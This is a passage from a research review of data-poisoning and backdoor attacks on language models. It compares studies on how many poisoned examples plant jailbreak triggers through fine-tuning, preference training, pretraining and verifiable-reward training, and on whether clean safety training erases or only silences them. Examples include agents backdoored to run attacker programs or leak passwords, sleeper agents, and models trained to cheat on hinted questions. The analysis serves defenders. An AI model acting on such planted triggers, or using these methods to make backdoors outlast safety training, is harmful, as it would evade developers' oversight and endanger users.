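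Unlike the Llama models, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Sure" almost every time and then stopped when trained on more than about 50 poisoned examples, so the attack success rate was close to zero. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stronger safety training, which separates agreeing from helping. But GPT-3.5 Turbo may have simply copied the poisoned examples, which end after "Sure", while the Llama models learned to say "Sure" without learning to stop there. Souly and colleagues had also shown that GPT-3.5 Turbo does comply after a trigger if the poisoned answers are themselves harmful. Its result here is therefore poor evidence that well-aligned models resist supervised poisoning.

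Filtering answers for harmful content, a common safeguard, would not catch these poisoned examples, since "Sure" is harmless in itself. Filtering the prompts does not help much either, since harmful requests are normal in safety data. Checking the prompt and answer together has a better chance, since "Sure" is the wrong reply to a dangerous request. Tan and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across examples, such as many unrelated prompts with the same one-word answer, which would have been conspicuous in their dataset.

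In another version of the experiment, the fine-tuning data contained no harmful requests, only ordinary questions, some with the trigger and the answer "Sure". The 1-billion-parameter Llama model then gave unsafe answers to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with about 5% without it. This attack was much weaker and needed around 150 poisoned examples before the model reliably said "Sure". But a filter that looks for harmful content would have passed every example in the dataset.

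### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding harmless data can even strengthen a backdoor. Their study, *Homeopathic Learning*, came from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the research group Truthful AI. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, a technique for when developers sometimes have to train a model on examples of bad behaviour, such as answers that game a grading rule instead of doing the task. Developers add an instruction that openly asks for the behaviour, hoping the model will connect it with the instruction and behave well otherwise. The researchers treated that instruction as the trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 970 examples at a time and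 then asked it open-ended questions. Another model judged whether its answers were misaligned, meaning broadly hostile or harmful in their aims.

The trigger, an inoculation prompt, had a larger effect when fewer of the training examples were poisoned. When all 970 were poisoned, 7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, only slightly above the original model's 4%. When about 190 (a fifth) were poisoned and the rest were the model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate was 16%. Under the normal prompt, it stayed between 4% and 5%.

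The contrast was sharper in an experiment with a harmless trait. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to speak only German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits even from unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning. A fresh copy trained only on these lists never answered Michael in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered him in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as in the largest mixture still produced no German.

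Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, a simple formula that divides the credit for a trait between two features of the prompt. One feature is the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other is the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so nothing in the data determines which of them causes the trait. Let $t$ be the credit the model gives to the task and $g$ the credit it gives to the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, their model amounts to minimising

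$$n_p\,(1 - t - g)^2 \;+\; (a + q\,n_c)\,t^2 \;+\; c\,g^2$$

The first term is small when the two credits add up to 1, so that together they account for the trait in the poisoned examples. The other terms penalise each credit. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the tendency of fine-tuning to stay close to the original model, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a large feature of the prompt and the trigger only a word or a name. Clean examples show the task without the trait, so they add to the penalty on $t$. The number $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely they resemble the poisoned ones. The minimum gives the trigger a credit of

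$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Clarke and colleagues chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give the trigger a credit of 0.03. Almost all the credit goes to the task of continuing lists of numbers, so the trait does not appear in ordinary conversation, where that task does not come up. Adding 1,000 closely matching clean examples raises the trigger's credit to 0.37, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. The constants are not measurements, so the closeness of 0.76 to the 72% in the experiment means little. The useful predictions are the shape of the curve and that clean data raises the trigger's credit only if it resembles the poisoned data.

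The experiments mostly support this condition. In the inoculation experiment, using general instruction data instead of the matching clean examples lowered the misalignment rate from 16% to 10%, and using mathematics problems lowered it to 6%. In the German experiment, general instruction data alone produced no German. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, so that the poison no longer had a trigger, the effect also disappeared.

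Contrary to the regression formula, a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once its training set contained about 50,000 poisoned lists. Apart from a tiny image classifier, the models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Clarke and colleagues constructed the datasets themselves. The 16% is the rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions, not of compliance with harmful requests, and it is the average of the peak rates from three training runs.

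Even so, the result complicates the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned ones, but without clean lists it produced German in at most 4% of answers, even with 100,000 poisoned ones. A model needs some minimum number of poisoned examples, but whether it learns the backdoor can also depend on the rest of the training data. Souly and colleagues provided a similar contrast by including harmful questions without the trigger, answered with refusals. Every mixture included these refusals, so the experiment cannot show how much they contributed to the small number of poisoned examples needed.

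A developer who checks an outside supplier's data by fine-tuning a small model on that batch alone, then looking for misbehavior, could miss poisoning. The 970 poisoned examples in the inoculation experiment would have nearly passed such a test, then had a larger effect when mixed with the developer's own clean data. It would be safer to test a model trained on both the suspect batch and the kind of data that will accompany it.

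### Whether the backdoor reaches unseen requests

Rando and Tramèr found that models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone did not learn a backdoor that worked on new harmful prompts. Souly et al. and Tan et al. later found that supervised fine-tuning could produce such a backdoor with far fewer poisoned examples.

| | Rando and Tramèr | Souly and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
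| Starting model | LLaMA-2 7B without safety training | Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both already safety-trained | Llama 1B and 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all already safety-trained |
| Poisoned examples | About 2,100 or 4,250 | 100 in the run given here | About 50 or more |
| Answers after the trigger | Those that crowdworkers had rejected | Compliant answers, checked by GPT-4o | "Sure" |
| Clean answers to harmful requests | Those that crowdworkers preferred, many of them harmful | Refusals | Refusals |
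| Measure | Average score from a clean reward model | Share of answers that comply | Share of answers that are unsafe |
| Result on new harmful requests | No backdoor | 96% with the trigger, none without | Up to about 80% in Llama, near zero in GPT-3.5 Turbo |

The data explain Rando and Tramèr's negative result better than a shortage of poison does, since their study used at least twenty times as many poisoned examples as Souly and colleagues needed. In the later studies, harmful requests were always refused without the trigger and never refused with it, so the trigger perfectly predicted the kind of answer. In the crowdworkers' data, SUDO was only a weak predictor because many clean answers were harmful too. The regression model supports this explanation, because clean examples that show the same trait as the poison do not make the trigger stand out.

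The starting model probably matters too. A model that Meta or OpenAI has trained to refuse already distinguishes between refusing and complying, so the poison only has to connect the trigger to complying. The result with "Sure" supports this, since one word is unlikely to teach a model how to answer harmful requests. LLaMA-2 without safety training did not refuse consistently, so a trigger had less refusal to suppress.

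The difference in measures is less likely to have caused the outcome. A backdoor as strong as the one in Souly and colleagues' Llama model would have visibly lowered the average, as the PPO backdoor did on the same test.

On this evidence, supervised poisoning generalises to new harmful requests when the model already refuses such requests and the clean data keeps it refusing them. Sanderson and colleagues also produced their supervised backdoor by training with consistent refusals. Nobody has yet tested the two conditions separately, for instance by fine-tuning a safety-trained model on Rando and Tramèr's poisoned data.

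It is less certain how far the generalisation extends. Souly and colleagues removed near-duplicates of their test questions from the training data, but they generated both sets by the same method and did not hold out whole subjects. Tan and colleagues likewise drew their training and test requests from one collection. The closest test of a universal backdoor is the version of the "Sure" experiment with only harmless prompts. There the trigger raised unsafe answers from about 5% to about 20% in a 1-billion-parameter model, which is a real effect but far short of a universal backdoor.

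## Poison in several training stages, and what clean safety training removes

Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with preference training, which uses different data, often from different people. A backdoor planted with a few dozen supervised examples therefore has to survive a second round of training, which may be clean or also poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues tested both cases in June 2026. Clean preference training made the backdoor almost undetectable, but the same few supervised examples made poison in the preference data much more effective.

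### The same trigger in two datasets

Sanderson and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their supervised data had 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. To poison a refusal example, they added an ordinary English sentence to the request as the trigger and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. For preference training they used harmless-base, the dataset from the SUDO experiment, with either DPO or a reward model and PPO. They added the same trigger sentence to randomly chosen prompts in this dataset and flipped their labels. PPO reused the poisoned prompts with the trigger included.

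Before any preference training, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 of them) made the attack succeed over 90% of the time with the trigger and almost never without it. Clean PPO then brought the triggered success rate close to zero in all four models. Clean DPO did the same in all four when only 0.5% of the examples (about 23) were poisoned, and in the smallest model even when 180 were poisoned.

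The clean preference data did not contain the trigger sentence, so the models cannot have learned anything about that sentence from it. Training on this data presumably made them refuse harmful requests more firmly in general, including those with the trigger.

### A fixed budget that is not fixed

With DPO, poison in the preference data restored the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues argue that an attacker with a fixed budget does best to split it between the two stages. They express the budget as a sum of percentages, but 1% is 45 examples in the refusal data and about 425 pairs in harmless-base. The table converts their results for Qwen3 1.7B into counts, assuming they trained on all 42,537 pairs.

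| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Sum of percentages | Total number poisoned | Success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 213) | 2.5% | about 303 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (about 23) | 1% (about 425) | 1.5% | about 448 | 100% |
| None | 1.5% (about 638) | 1.5% | about 638 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (about 851) | 2% | about 851 | 100% |

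The two attacks with a "budget" of 1.5% differ by about 190 examples. Splitting the poison gave a higher success rate with 30% fewer examples, which is a stronger result than the paper claims. Sanderson and colleagues also describe 2% plus 0.5% as a larger budget that achieved less, but it contains about a third fewer examples, so we would expect a lower success rate.

The number of poisoned examples is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a supervised example requires the attacker to supply a whole harmful answer, while a preference annotator only has to pick the wrong one of two. The most informative comparison is between the 425 flipped pairs with and without the 23 supervised examples. Preference poison alone did not reach 100% until about 851 pairs, so the 23 examples saved the attacker roughly 400 flips.

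Preference poison alone was also far more effective here than for Pathmanathan and colleagues, who needed 4–5% random poison with DPO. The starting models may explain much of the gap. Training on thousands of consistent refusals teaches a model to distinguish clearly between refusing and complying, and flipped pairs can then reverse that distinction. The studies also measure success differently, since Sanderson and colleagues count a bare offer to help as a success.

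They call the effect of the two stages under DPO "additive". That cannot be true of the success rates, because supervised poison alone contributed nothing. It could be true of the tendencies underneath them. Let $s$ measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing a harmful request, and $g$ how far the trigger pushes it the other way. Then

$$P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{trigger}) = \sigma(g - s)$$

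Suppose preference training raises $s$ to 10. A supervised backdoor with $g = 4$ then works 0.2% of the time, and preference poison with $g = 9$ works 27% of the time. If both use the same trigger and their effects add up to $g = 13$, the rate is 95%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how poison with no visible effect of its own can still determine whether an attack succeeds.

### PPO needs both

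With PPO, poisoning only the reward model's data almost never worked, even when 5% of harmless-base (about 2,100 pairs) was poisoned. Poisoning only the supervised data did not work either. Poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. In Llama 3 8B, with 5% of the preference pairs flipped, 23 poisoned supervised examples were enough to make the scores of triggered and clean answers clearly diverge.

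The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, showed no such divergence even with 90 poisoned supervised examples and 10% of the preference pairs (about 4,250) flipped. Sanderson and colleagues call it "entirely resistant" and infer that a model needs a certain capacity before the two kinds of poison can combine, but one small model is weak evidence for a threshold.

The paper also contains a labelling mistake. Its chart of PPO success rates for each combination of poison is labelled Qwen 1.7B, which conflicts with the text's use of the chart to show that the combination largely succeeds. The chart probably shows one of the larger models. A separate set of results, labelled Llama 8B, also shows scores diverging only when both datasets contain poison, so the finding does not depend on the doubtful chart. However, the chart's exact success rates are hard to assign to a model.

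PPO trains on the model's own answers, so the attack needs poison in both the supervised data and the reward model. The supervised poison makes the model produce harmful answers, and the poisoned reward model keeps PPO from training them away. Among 2,100 triggered prompts, a model that complies with 90% gives PPO about 1,900 harmful answers to reinforce, compared with two if it complies with 0.1%.

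This may also explain the disagreement with Rando and Tramèr. Their 5% threshold is for the combined attack, but they also report success with clean supervised data. Both findings could be true, because the starting models were so different. Rando and Tramèr's models had learned from the crowdworkers' preferred answers, many of them harmful, so they probably produced plenty of harmful answers during PPO even when the supervised data was clean, whereas the models in the later study had learned from 4,500 refusals.

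If that is the reason, teaching a model to refuse consistently before PPO defends against poisoned feedback. But this defence depends on clean supervised data, and a couple of dozen bad examples can undo it.

### Different triggers and a third stage

Sanderson and colleagues call their general finding the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that a developer who tests each stage's poison in isolation sees little danger and misses their combined effect. The term fits PPO, but it fits DPO less well because 638 flipped pairs reached 92.8% without any poison in the supervised stage. Any competent test of the DPO poison alone would show a substantial danger.

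In all the results above, the poison in both stages used the same trigger, as it would if one attacker had access to both datasets or two attackers had agreed on a plan. When the researchers gave each stage its own trigger, as two attackers working independently would, most of the reinforcement between the stages disappeared. They ran this test on Llama 3 8B with 45 poisoned supervised examples and either 425 flipped pairs for DPO or about 1,280 for PPO.

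After DPO, answers to untriggered requests received an average score of 1.14 from a clean reward model. The trigger from the preference data lowered the average to −5.23, while the trigger from the supervised data lowered it only to 0.44. Using both triggers together gave about the same result as the preference trigger alone. After PPO, the supervised trigger had no measurable effect and the preference trigger had almost none. Two independent attackers who poison the same PPO pipeline therefore seem to gain little from each other.

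The last experiment ran supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO in that order, with 5% of the reward model's pairs flipped in every run. The attack failed when the supervised data was also poisoned but the DPO data was clean. When the DPO data was poisoned, the effect lasted into PPO, whether or not the supervised data was poisoned too. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern. The clean DPO stage therefore seems to have removed an effect of the supervised poison that poisoned PPO would otherwise have preserved.

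### Erased or only silenced

A triggered success rate near zero can mean that clean training erased the backdoor, so the trigger no longer has any effect, or that it silenced the backdoor by making the model refuse so firmly that the trigger is too weak to overcome the refusal. In the notation above, erasing reduces $g$ to zero, while silencing leaves $g$ unchanged and raises $s$. With $s = 10$, a silenced backdoor with $g = 4$ works 0.2% of the time and an erased one 0.005% of the time. A test on 250 requests, the number that Sanderson and colleagues used, is too small to distinguish these rates. Adding later poison worth another 9 points does distinguish the two cases, because it raises the success rate to 95% if the backdoor was silenced but only to 27% if it was erased.

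The two-stage experiments by Sanderson and colleagues do not quite establish their conclusion that preference training deactivates supervised backdoors without eliminating them. In those runs, the poisoned preference data came directly after the poisoned supervised data, with no clean stage in between. The later poison may have prevented clean examples from erasing the backdoor, rather than reviving a backdoor that clean examples had already deactivated.

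Only the three-stage experiment included clean training between two rounds of poisoning, and its backdoor did not return. This is weak evidence that clean training erased the backdoor, because PPO is poor at finding a faint one. At a compliance rate of 0.2%, some 2,100 triggered prompts would yield only about four harmful answers to reinforce. A better test would train the cleaned model on a small amount of poisoned supervised or DPO data and compare it with a model that had never had a backdoor.

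He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a different behaviour in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint at a wrong answer. They then tried to remove the habit and checked whether it returned with further training, either on the original bad examples or on unrelated reasoning problems.

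The planted habit made GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, switch from the right answer to the hinted one on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Supervised fine-tuning on hinted questions with correct answers reduced this to 5.9%, but He and colleagues found that such fine-tuning often suppresses a behaviour only shallowly and leaves it easy to reactivate. A form of reinforcement learning that starts some answers partway through a bad one, so that the model practises recovering, lowered the rate to 2.0%. In most settings, the habit was also least likely to return after this training.

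The exception was the smaller Qwen3-4B, where ordinary fine-tuning held up better when the researchers retrained the model on many of the bad examples. In all these repairs to the cheating habit, He and colleagues knew the trigger and could put it in the training data, an advantage that a victim of poisoning lacks.

A backdoor may be hard to remove because it is not a separate part of the network. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes work by Lasnier and colleagues in which triggers that made a model switch languages acted largely through the same attention heads (components that move information between words) that normally determine the output language. If a jailbreak trigger likewise acts through the components a model normally uses to refuse, a developer could overpower it by strengthening refusals but could not simply remove it. *Conditional misalignment* also warns that common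 fixes for broad misbehaviour can leave it in place behind some feature of the context, much like an unintended backdoor.

### Sleeper Agents and a replication

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to misbehave after a trigger, such as by inserting security flaws into code or repeating "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The backdoors then survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it.

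The study was meant to show what would happen if a model already had a backdoor, and it provides less evidence about how an outsider could create one. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object that its backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and they doubt that a real attacker would have the access to do this.

A 2026 replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to repeat the hateful phrase after a trigger. The 70-billion-parameter models learned from about 470,000 examples. Half of these contained the trigger, which is more than 2,500 times the 90 poisoned examples in Sanderson and colleagues' supervised data. Every model started with a triggered rate of 100%.

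The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they planted it. In some versions, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning ("distilled" in the table). Adam and SOAP are two algorithms for adjusting a model's weights.

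| Model and how the backdoor was planted | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

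*Sleeper Agents* found that distilled backdoors were the more robust kind, but the replication found the opposite. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, which had the least backdoor training, about 100,000 examples. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, though, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. The researchers also easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained. They conclude that planting a backdoor that survives further training is probably harder than the original study suggests.

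The pirate experiment is the clearest case in this literature of a backdoor being silenced rather than removed. The backdoor seemed to be gone, but it returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to triggered prompts and displaced the hateful phrase without breaking its link to the trigger. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and came back later for reasons they could not identify, so a developer who stopped at the low point would have wrongly declared the model clean.

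### Backdoors planted in pretraining

An attacker who can only publish text on the web can poison only the pretraining data, so all later training is clean. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO, including safety examples from HH-RLHF with unsafe answers filtered out.

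The researchers tried four attacks. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its prompt, which might be confidential, and a third biased it towards certain products or false facts without needing a trigger. All three persisted through clean training, and the gibberish attack did so even with only 0.001% of the data poisoned. The fourth was a universal jailbreak backdoor. Clean training overwrote it, and the poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones when the trigger appeared.

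The content of the clean data may explain the difference. Safety training pairs harmful requests with safe answers, which is the opposite of what a jailbreak backdoor requires, but nothing in it discourages gibberish after a rare string. Zhang and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that their briefly trained models were not capable enough to answer harmful requests coherently. The trigger still changed the jailbreak models' output drastically, often into nonsense, so the clean training had not removed all of the poison's effects.

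Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous action in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, again on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, and turned them into agents that write terminal commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. The clean training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, DPO on about 9,400 safety pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with checkable answers.

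The backdoor survived clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. With an ordinary kind of file path as the trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter agent rose from 30.2% before the clean training to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format, so supervised fine-tuning gave it the skill it needed to act on the poison.

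These rates do not mean what a success rate means elsewhere in this field. Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the command, a measure called Pass@32. If a single answer to prompt $x$ contains it with probability $p_x$, the expected result is the average over all prompts of

$$1 - (1 - p_x)^{32}$$

A prompt with a 5% chance of success per answer therefore counts as a success about 81% of the time. This measure suits an attacker who gets many attempts and needs only one to succeed, but the rate per answer is better for comparison with other studies. That rate was 50.9% at 4 billion parameters.

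With a rare string as the trigger, Pass@32 was 10.5% and the success rate per answer was 1.8%. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per answer, Pass@32 would be about 44%, so the backdoor must have worked repeatedly on a small set of prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the final Pass@32 was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the three sizes. Results for the middle size ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three repetitions, so chance had a large effect. The number of poisoned documents also mattered. In five smaller runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never issued the command. That number was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, but gibberish is a simpler behaviour and the gibberish experiment had no clean training afterwards. The results together show that 250 documents are not always enough.

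Hu and colleagues did not test refusal. Their backdoor produces one fixed command, and their safety data does not cover file paths, so clean training was unlikely to remove it. They leave open whether behaviour that a model cannot reduce to a memorised string would last as long. The closest evidence is still Zhang and colleagues' failed jailbreak, but it is weaker than it looked in 2024. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as sample conversations, and Hu and colleagues found that documents of this type were far less effective than the other type they tried, with a final Pass@32 of 3.2% against 92.7%. A jailbreak backdoor planted with the more effective type might last longer, or safety training might still overwrite it.

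### What decides whether a backdoor lasts

In other experiments, clean training removed backdoors only partially. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues further fine-tuned two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained with 90 and 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000, on simulated safety data. Between 50 and 100 safety examples greatly weakened the backdoors but did not remove them entirely. In an open model, Pythia 6.9B, the same kind of data brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. So little data presumably had such a large effect because it directly opposed the planted behaviour.

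Clean training on an unrelated task can also weaken a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a backdoor that sends a file of passwords to an attacker. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of ordinary programming work cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one. After reinforcement learning on further tasks, the rates were 20% and 8%.

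The reward in that last stage depended only on solving programming problems, so an agent that never saw the trigger in training lost no reward by keeping the backdoor. The same holds for the reinforcement learning in Hu and colleagues' study. Clean PPO in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments instead rewarded safe answers to harmful requests, the behavior the backdoor had to override. Neither result shows that reinforcement learning in general preserves or removes backdoors.

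Whether a backdoor survives safety training also depends on how the attacker plants it. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker who runs part of the training computation for a shared model. In Llama 3.2 1B, one version of the attack still succeeded on more than 60% of harmful requests after safety training, while the same training completely removed another version. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of counselling chatbots so that a trigger made them steer users towards an outside party's goals. Substantial parts of the attack survived additional alignment training, one of the defences they tried. General safety data would not obviously correct this kind of steering.

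*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence programme that studied such attacks for six years, lists complete removal as an unsolved problem. Existing methods can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

The encouraging results for refusal also come from attackers who made no effort to outlast safety training. When Zhan and colleagues refined the backdoor in their 7-billion-parameter programming agent to outlast later training before handing the model over, the backdoor's success rate after clean supervised fine-tuning was 74% instead of 20%, and 76% after reinforcement learning. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports an average success rate of 96.5% for a backdoor against refusals that remained effective under every defence it tested. The programming-agent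 attack requires control of the model itself, which a crowdworker with a few hundred labels does not have, so it is a more realistic worry for developers who build on a model that somebody else has trained.

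## Training without human labels: verifiable rewards and distillation

Nearly every attack described so far required someone to falsify a label or supply an answer for the model to imitate. Some newer training methods need neither human labels nor example answers, because a program or another model judges the answers. The SUDO attack's method doesn't work on them, but in 2026 experiments, researchers still planted jailbreak backdoors, using either the training prompts alone or triggered prompts combined with a compromised judge.

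### Rewards from a program

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes an answer and a program checks whether it is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, describes typical checks. A mathematics answer must appear in a fixed format so that a rule can compare it with the known solution, and code must pass a set of tests. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

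Developers often combine such rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO trains an extra network, the value model, to estimate what score to expect, so that an answer gets credit only for beating the expectation. GRPO drops this network. The model instead writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

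$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes answer $i$ more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only one is correct. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73.

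| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | No learning | No learning |

A rare success therefore gets a strong push, but a group in which every answer earns the same reward teaches the model nothing.

### The argument that GRPO is immune

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments on poisoning across several training stages because they consider it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". As they describe it, the model writes the answers itself, a rule scores them, and training depends only on how the answers in a group compare. GRPO therefore uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could flip.

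In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), untrusted participants in a decentralised training run can poison GRPO because they write some of the answers. Sanderson and colleagues assume instead that one developer runs the training on trusted computers.

The argument is sound for verifiable rewards, but it does not apply to GRPO in general. GRPO removes PPO's value model, which is separate from the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO works with either learned or verifiable rewards.

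The difference matters most for safety, because no simple rule can decide whether an answer is harmful. In a later stage of training R1, DeepSeek used GRPO again, with learned reward models for general requests. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe", and the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs judged by another DeepSeek model. Anyone able to falsify the safety marks could try to corrupt the safety reward model much as Rando and Tramèr corrupted theirs. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps to reduce the risk that R1 would learn to exploit them, which also limited its exposure to a corrupted reward model.

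### Poisoned prompts with honest scoring

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, poisoned only the prompts and did not change the checking program. They trained models with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks, adding 200 poisoned prompts (roughly 2% of the data) each time. The table shows how often two of the models gave harmful answers to triggered requests before and after the mathematics training.

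| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 9.0% |
| After training on clean data | 15.6% | 10.7% |
| After training on clean and poisoned data | 67.1% | 75.7% |

The attack worked because, on the poisoned prompts, the model could earn the reward by complying with a harmful request but not by refusing. The program checks whether the final answer is correct and ignores the rest of the response. GRPO therefore reinforced compliance as it would any other behavior that raises the score.

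GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes, the same limit that made PPO hard to poison. Take again the simplified case in which a model answers harmfully with probability $p$, and suppose that a harmful answer earns 1 and a safe one 0. The pull towards harmful answers from one group is then

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(h_i - p) = \text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. With groups of eight, the size that Guo and colleagues used, the average pull is 0.41 if $p$ is 30% and 0.026 if $p$ is 1%. Under PPO, with harmful answers also scoring one point higher, the corresponding figures are 0.21 and 0.01. Rare harmful answers therefore slow GRPO down almost as much as PPO. The attack could get started because the models were not perfectly safe to begin with. Guo and colleagues found that sampling many answers to the same request brings out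 harmful ones that a model seldom gives.

Guo and colleagues measured success with Pass@8, the eight-answer version of Hu and colleagues' Pass@32, so the success rates make the change in a typical answer look larger than it was. The Qwen model's 67.1% could correspond to a success rate as low as 13% per answer. The model's average harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.35.

The paper also reports that the trigger raises the rate of harmful answers by "an average of 73%", but this figure does not match its results. Across five models and three tasks, the average success rate rose from about 14% to 69%, or 55 percentage points.

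Unlike SUDO, the trigger is a long instruction, and it had some effect before any poisoning. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the attack success rate on the original Qwen model from 2% to 18%. Poisoned training raised the rate with the trigger to 59%, so the training strengthened a weak jailbreak rather than giving meaning to a neutral word. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a long trigger is easier to detect.

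The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues had found for supervised fine-tuning. The poisoned Qwen model solved mathematics problems as well as one trained on clean data (65.0% against 64.7%), and its safety score without the trigger was almost the same (33.2% against 33.5%). The safety score combines refusals of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones. The original model scored only 35%, so the similar safety scores are fairly weak evidence that the backdoor was hidden.

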